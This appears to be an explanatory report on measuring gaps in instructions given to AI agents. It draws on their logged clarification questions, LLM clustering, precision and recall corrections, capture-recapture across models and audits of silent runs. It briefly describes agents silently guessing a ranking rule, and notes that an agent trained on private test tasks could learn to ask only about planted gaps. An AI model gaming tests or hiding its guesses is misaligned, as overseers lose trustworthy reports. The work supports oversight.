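In crowd work, a requester posts small tasks online, such as labeling texts, for many workers to complete. The workers usually depend on written instructions from someone they have never met, much as an agent does. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a tool for setting up these tasks, reports that 28% of 56 sampled tasks had incomplete, unrelated or ambiguous instructions.

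Several systems ask workers to help fix unclear instructions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes one by Manam and Quinn that lets workers ask questions about the instructions or edit them. Another, TaskMate, has workers look for ambiguities before the requester releases the whole task.

In *Prototype Tasks* (2017), three to seven paid workers try a task before its launch and comment on it. The requester then uses their comments and results to revise the task. One worker wanted the instructions to explain what to do about a broken link. Another worker's complaint, about earning three cents for 40 minutes' work, may have been fair but didn't identify a gap in the instructions.

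Instructions may be easier to repair in one respect when they are written for agents rather than crowd workers, because an agent can't turn down a template for being long. According to *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), more detailed instructions can improve results, but fewer workers take on the task because they have more to read.

A small trial before launch is less informative with agents than with people, however, because copies of one model may all interpret "top customers" the same way, while seven workers may interpret it differently. The company would be more likely to notice the ambiguity if it ran the trial with several models.

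Shared blind spots also make it riskier to let agents edit their own instructions. If a crowd worker misreads a line and rewrites it, another worker may soon correct it, but if an agent writes "rank by revenue" into the template, agents on later runs have no reason to ask, even for regions whose managers wanted to rank by order count. The company should therefore have a person approve each edit and keep the original wording in the log.

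## Methods for turning logged questions into estimates of gaps

Tadt and colleagues had to read building contractors' requests one at a time to find out why they were made. An overseer of AI agents can record the useful details from the start and leave much of the reading to a language model. No study appears to have applied the whole procedure to agents' questions, but researchers have tried several of the steps with agents. The other steps come from statistics, wildlife biology and software inspection.

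| Step | Has anyone done this with agents? |
|---|---|
| Separate clarification requests from permission and access | Yes, Anthropic with Claude Code |
| Sort questions by type | Yes, Vijayvargiya and colleagues |
| Group questions that ask the same thing | In part: Anthropic grouped Claude Code's reasons for stopping |
| Divide by the number of runs | Yes, in most tests of agents |
| Rank by harm | In part: Pu and colleagues ranked details to delete from tasks, not logged questions |
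| Correct for precision and recall | Researchers have measured both rates, but the correction is borrowed |
| Adjust for small samples | No, borrowed from statistics |
| Estimate unseen gaps from two models | No, borrowed from wildlife biology and software inspection |
| Retest with planted gaps | Yes, to compare models, but not to interpret a company's log |
| Find which missing details matter most | Yes, Vijayvargiya and colleagues |

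### From a log to a ranked list

For each question, the overseer logs the task template, the model version, the step at which the agent asked, the question's wording and options, the answer, and whether the requester later accepted the work. Runs without a question also need an entry, because the share of runs that led to a question can't be calculated without them. If the company limits interruptions, the log should also include the questions that the limit blocked, labeled as blocked.

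The outcome is the only field that shows whether guessing did harm, though it is easy to leave out. In the sales example, the reports were all correct when the agent asked, but a third were wrong when it guessed. If every guess had been right, there would be little reason to add the missing line.

The overseer then moves requests for permission and access to a separate list. This would remove nearly a quarter of Claude Code's stops in Anthropic's sample.

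The next step is to sort the questions by type of gap. A company can start with researchers' categories but may need different ones for its own log. Vijayvargiya and colleagues developed theirs from 112 software reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified. Two researchers separately labeled the first 30, compared their labels and settled the differences, then worked through the rest in batches. They tested the resulting six categories on 50 more reports and didn't need to add any. After that, a language model could do the labeling. A company could do the same with about a hundred of its agents' questions.

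Within each type, the overseer groups the questions that ask for the same thing, then divides the number of runs with such a question by the total number of runs of the template. A run with two questions about ranking counts once. This gives a question rate for each point, which the overseer can compare across templates that run at different frequencies.

Ranking by frequency and ranking by harm can give opposite orders, as in these made-up figures for eight weeks:

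| Missing detail | Runs | Question rate | Wrong guesses | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours for slides | 40 | 50% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| How to rank customers | 160 | 25% | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Which invoices to pay | 50 | 10% | 9 | 100 | 900 |

The question about slides comes up in the largest share of runs, but the invoices cost 90 times as much.

If nobody has recorded the outcomes, the overseer needs another way to judge harm. Pu and colleagues had a language model give each piece of information in a task two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how critical it is and one for how easily an agent could guess it. They then ranked the pieces by

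priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A ranking rule that is critical (1) and half guessable (0.5) has a priority of 0.5. A payment limit that is critical and impossible to guess has a priority of 1. An overseer could multiply the priority by the number of runs. The priority is coarse, since it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a model estimates it before any agent has tried the task. Pu and colleagues used it to choose which details to delete, then ran agents to see what actually happened.

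### Grouping by a language model

A person can group forty questions by hand but not forty thousand. Anthropic built a tool named Clio to find patterns in people's conversations with its Claude models, and much the same method would work on questions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what the user wanted.
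2. A program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A stronger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations would have cost about $49 at the prices of the time. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is encouraging, but conversations about cooking and software are easier to tell apart than two questions about a sales report.

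The groups depend largely on the set question put to the model in the first step. If the model summarises the topic of each logged question, "How should I rank customers?" and "Which customers are still active?" may both end up under "customers". An overseer would do better to have it summarise what the agent needs to know.

Embeddings can also misjudge technical questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues needed to recognise similar questions when they trained CLARITI, their model for asking about software reports. They expected embeddings to produce both false matches and missed ones, so they had a language model compare the questions instead. Comparing every pair in a large log would take far too long, but a company could use embeddings to form rough groups and then have a model split or merge them. A person should still read a few questions from each group. As Tamkin and colleagues warn, a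 broad title can hide an important subtopic, and two groups can describe the same thing. If questions about ranking are split evenly between two groups, the gap will look half as common as it is.

Rare gaps are harder to estimate. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare patterns, however serious. Anthropic applied similar minimums in its study of agents, so part of the results leaves out kinds of work that only a few customers do.

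In a company, such a rule could hide some of the most expensive gaps. Suppose the finance department runs a tax template once at the end of each year, and the agent asks which exchange rate to use. A minimum of ten questions per group would exclude this question from the results every year. Requiring a minimum number of requesters is even stricter, because a template may have only one or two.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it drops the minimums and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. An overseer could apply minimums only to summaries that circulate widely, and keep a private list of the questions that fit no large group. If the list were sorted by the loss a mistake would cause, the question about the exchange rate would be near the top.

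### Correcting for needless questions and missed gaps

Some questions in the log concern no real gap, and many real gaps have no question. If the overseer knows the agent's precision and recall, a single formula corrects for both:

estimated gaps = questions × precision / recall.

Multiplying the number of questions by precision removes the needless ones, and dividing by recall adds the gaps the agent missed. The table applies this to 200 questions about software tasks, using the rates Elfeki and colleagues measured on tasks with planted gaps.

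| Model that asked | Precision | Recall | Questions about real gaps | Estimated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.7% | 35.8% | 55 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 60.6% | 30.8% | 121 | 394 |

The same 200 questions from GPT-5.4-Pro would therefore indicate two and a half times as many gaps. An overseer who compared two departments using different models by their raw number of questions would miss this difference.

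The formula counts a gap once for every run in which it occurs. If agents ask about "top customers" in 5 of 20 runs, and precision is 100% and recall is 25%, the formula gives an estimate of 20 gaps. All 20 come from the same missing line, so the overseer has one repair to make.

This method also assumes one relevant question per gap. The estimate will be too high if an agent asks twice about the same detail, and too low if it covers two gaps in a single question. *HIL-BENCH* makes this assumption fairly safe by requiring that the answer to one gap not reveal another. In real tasks, one answer can fill two gaps, as when a manager who explains how to rank customers also mentions the reporting period.

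The published figures allow a rough check of the formula. Each model's average number of questions per task, multiplied by its precision and divided by its recall, should equal the number of gaps per task, which averages 3.8 in *HIL-BENCH*. For software tasks, the formula gives between 3.5 and 4.1 across the four models. For database tasks, the results range from 1.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 5.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly because the published rates are averages over tasks, whereas the formula needs totals. The correction can be off by half even on the benchmark's own data, so 155 and 394 are better read as "about 150" and "about 400".

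A larger risk is that the rates won't hold outside the benchmark. *HIL-BENCH* has no complete tasks, and every question about a complete task is needless. Suppose Claude asks 4.7 questions per incomplete task, as it did in the software tests, and about 1.3 of them concern a real gap. Suppose it also asks one needless question per complete task. If only 10 of 100 tasks are incomplete, it asks 137 questions, of which 13 concern a gap. Precision then falls from 27.7% to 9.5%, and the estimate from 200 questions falls from about 155 gaps to about 53.

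The overseer can estimate precision directly instead of taking it from a benchmark. Two people could read a random 50 of the 200 questions and judge how many concern a real gap. If 20 do, precision is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so roughly 50 to 110 of the 200 questions concern a gap.

Recall is much harder to measure because the log doesn't include gaps the agents didn't ask about. The benchmark's recall may be too high an estimate for ordinary work, since agents tend to ask less often about details they can guess.

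### Templates with few runs

A template that has run only a few times can reach the top of the ranking by chance. If agents ask questions in 2 of 3 runs of one template and 900 of 3,000 runs of another, the question rates are 67% and 30%, but the first rate would be 33% if agents had asked in one fewer run.

Statisticians often deal with this by starting from an assumption about what rates are typical, called a prior, and letting the data shift it. A Beta(2,18) prior treats each template as though the overseer had already seen 20 runs, two of them with a question. The estimated rate becomes

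(runs with a question + 2) / (runs + 20).

| Template | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 questions in 3 runs | 67% | 17% | 5–35% |
| 900 questions in 3,000 runs | 30% | 30% | 28–32% |

The large template now ranks first. If agents kept asking at the same pace, the small one would overtake it, since 8 questions in 12 runs would give an adjusted rate of 31%.

The choice of prior matters for small templates but makes little difference after 3,000 runs. Beta(2,18) averages 10%, which is reasonable if agents ask in about 10% of runs across the company's other templates. Beta(1,9), a weaker prior with the same average, would put the small template's estimate at 23%.

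The adjustment removes some of the effect of chance from the ranking, but it doesn't account for silent guesses. If recall is 30% and every question is sound, a template with an adjusted rate of 30% may have a gap in every run. The small template's two questions are still worth reading after the adjustment, especially if the template handles large payments, because reading them takes only a minute.

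### Estimating unseen gaps from two models

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. Software inspectors use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates this use to 1992. The more two inspectors' findings overlap, the fewer faults probably remain to be found. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes this reasoning as a way to decide whether to continue an inspection.

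For agents, the inspectors would be two models working on the same tasks. Suppose one asks about 40 real gaps, the other asks about 30, and 20 gaps appear in both lists. The first model found 20 of the second one's 30, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all gaps, its 40 must be two thirds of 60. As a formula,

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the models found 50 different gaps (40 + 30 − 20), so the estimate leaves 10 that neither asked about.

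The overseer has to remove needless questions before applying the formula. If each model also asked ten needless questions and no two of them matched, the lists would have 50 and 40 entries with the same overlap of 20, and the estimate would be 100.

Another error is harder to correct and makes the estimate too low. The formula treats the models as independent, so that a gap one model misses is no harder than any other for the second model to find. In practice, some gaps are obvious to both models and others to neither. Suppose the tasks have 60 gaps that a model might notice and 40 that no current model notices. The two lists could still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, which would give an estimate of 60 when the true total is 100.

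Different models are likely to miss some of the same gaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies. The study measured wrong answers rather than missed gaps, but if two models shared a wrong belief about what "top" means, neither would have a reason to ask.

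Data from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) show how far off the estimate can be. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had different models review them. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. The formula estimates 102 errors in total, 17 of them missed by both models, but both actually missed 65. Independent reviewers would have shared about 24 errors, not 35.

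Song found that adding a second model caught more errors than having the same model review twice. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. This may be partly because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song studied reviews of finished work, and nobody seems to have tried the estimate on clarification requests.

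*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four human inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the estimates are substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and proposed a correction based on experience. An overseer could get such a correction from planted gaps. In Song's test, multiplying the estimate by about 1.5 would have given the right total, and the same factor would raise an estimate of 60 gaps to about 90. However, the planted gaps would have to be about as hard to notice as the company's own. It is safer to treat the uncorrected estimate as a minimum.

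### Checking the silent runs

The company can also measure how many gaps an agent misses by keeping a fixed set of tasks, some with planted gaps and some complete, and running all of them whenever it changes the model, the harness or the instructions about asking. The incomplete tasks give the agent's recall, and the complete ones show how often it asks unnecessarily. The overseer can then tell whether a change in the log reflects a change in the agent.

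*HIL-BENCH* has a useful format for recording planted gaps. For each gap, Elfeki and colleagues store its type, a description, the correct answer and several ways an agent might phrase the question, so that a program can recognise it. They also keep 100 of their 300 tasks private. A company should keep its test tasks private too, because an agent trained on them could learn to ask only about those gaps.

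The set of planted gaps has to be fairly large. An overseer would need nearly 300 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 30% to 20%. With 50, the margin of error on a recall of 30% is about 13 points either way, so all but the largest changes would be hard to tell from chance.

Repeated runs of the same task can reveal where an agent guesses, without anyone planting gaps. Pu and colleagues identified their divergent tasks this way, by comparing which checks each finished run passed. An overseer could run the sales template several times for one region, with the same data each time, and compare the customers listed. If an agent ranks by revenue two thirds of the time and by order count the rest, the lists from three runs in which it asks nothing will differ 67% of the time, and the lists from five such runs will differ 86% of the time.

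A difference between repeated runs doesn't always point to a gap, since the agent may have made a mistake in one run. Repeats can also miss a gap. If the agent always ranks by revenue, the runs will agree even when the manager wanted a different ranking. The repeats should run on a copy of the company's systems, so that a payments agent doesn't pay the same invoice five times.

Only a review of silent runs can catch a guess like that. A reviewer opens a random sample of runs without questions and looks for choices that nothing in the template or the files supports. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives a formula for the share of errors among answers that nobody has reviewed, and the same arithmetic applies here. If each run has at most one gap, then

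share of silent runs with a gap = *g*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *q*),

where *g* is the share of all runs with a gap, *R* is gap recall and *q* is the question rate. In the made-up audit of 100 runs, these were 40%, 30% and 18%, so 34% of silent runs had a gap.

An overseer doesn't know *g* or *R* but can estimate them from a sample. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs in the same proportions. The log contains 180 questions, and a reader judges that 120 of them concern real gaps. The overseer draws 50 of the 820 silent runs and finds a gap in 17, or 34%. That suggests about 280 missed gaps and 400 in total, so recall is about 30%. Because the sample is small, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 41%. Unlike a benchmark rate, this estimate describes the company's own tasks, and the overseer can use it in the correction formula.

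The sample has to be random. If reviewers open only the runs that managers complained about, they will find many gaps and greatly underestimate recall. Reviewers can also miss gaps, particularly if they read "top customers" the same way the model does. Asking the regional managers what they wanted would help.

### Finding which missing details matter most

An overseer with a long list of gaps may want to know which kinds of detail a template needs most. The importance of each is hard to judge when several are missing, because the effect of adding one depends on which others are already there.

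Suppose a template lacks both the ranking rule and the reporting period. Agents produce a correct report 20% of the time with neither, 60% with only the rule, 30% with only the period and 100% with both. The rule adds 40 percentage points if it is added first and 70 if second, while the period adds 10 if first and 40 if second. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is each item's average contribution over every possible order. Here it is 55 points for the rule and 25 for the period, which add up to the whole improvement of 80.

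Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how important each type of information was, and based CLARITI's training reward on these estimates. They had an agent attempt the 700 incomplete reports without asking any questions. Each report was missing one to three randomly chosen types of information. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete versions. They then trained three kinds of statistical model to predict success from the types of information present, and calculated how much each type of information contributed to the predictions. Error information had the highest value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had a value of 0.057.

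Another reason to be careful with this ranking, besides the overlapping margins of error, is that the researchers averaged the size of each contribution and ignored its direction. A type of information that confused the agent could therefore score as highly as one that helped. The predictive models were right more than 80% of the time, which the researchers compare with 52% for always predicting the more common result. But if agents failed on about 76% of the reports, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time, unless the researchers balanced the data first.

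The paper also gives contradictory figures for how often people leave out particular details. It argues that the details most often omitted aren't the ones that affect success most. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of badly underspecified reports and error information from 33%, but the table of categories has these figures the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most important one, so an overseer would put it first whether ranking by frequency or by importance.

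Hiding the details at random was a strength of the experiment. In an ordinary log, the departments that leave out the ranking rule may also have the most difficult reports, and that difficulty could be what causes their failures. A company can avoid this problem by testing copies of a template with different details left out. Three details give eight possible versions, so running each version 20 times would take 160 runs.

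### The "top customers" template

After eight weeks, agents have asked how to rank customers in 40 of the sales template's 160 runs, a rate of 25%, or 23% with the small-sample adjustment. All the managers answered "revenue", and their corrections show that in another 40 runs agents wrongly ranked by order count without asking. The overseer therefore adds the line about net revenue.

Over the next four weeks, agents don't ask about ranking in any of the 80 runs. At the old rate they would have asked about 20 times, so this can't reasonably be chance. But suppose the company also switched to a new model that month. The questions could then have stopped either because the new line answered them or because the new model asks less.

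The quickest check is to look at templates that nobody has changed. If agents still ask about those as often as before, the new model probably isn't much quieter in general. It might still be quieter about ranking, so the overseer also runs the old template on the new model, using a copy of the data:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% | not tested |
| New model, if only the repair explains the fall | about 25% | 0% |
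| New model, if it no longer asks about ranking | about 0% | 0% |

Twenty independent runs of the old template on the new model would be enough, since a model that still asked at the old rate would almost certainly ask at least once. If the old model is still available, running the new template on it would complete the comparison.

The overseer should count only questions about ranking, because the new line may raise other questions. An agent that now knows to use net revenue might ask whether to subtract refunds that customers have requested but not yet received. The total could then stay the same even though the repair worked.

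If the new model also asks no questions about the old template, the absence of questions about the new template is no evidence that the repair worked. The overseer then has to check the reports, starting with the regions where ranking customers by revenue and by order count would put different customers at the top.
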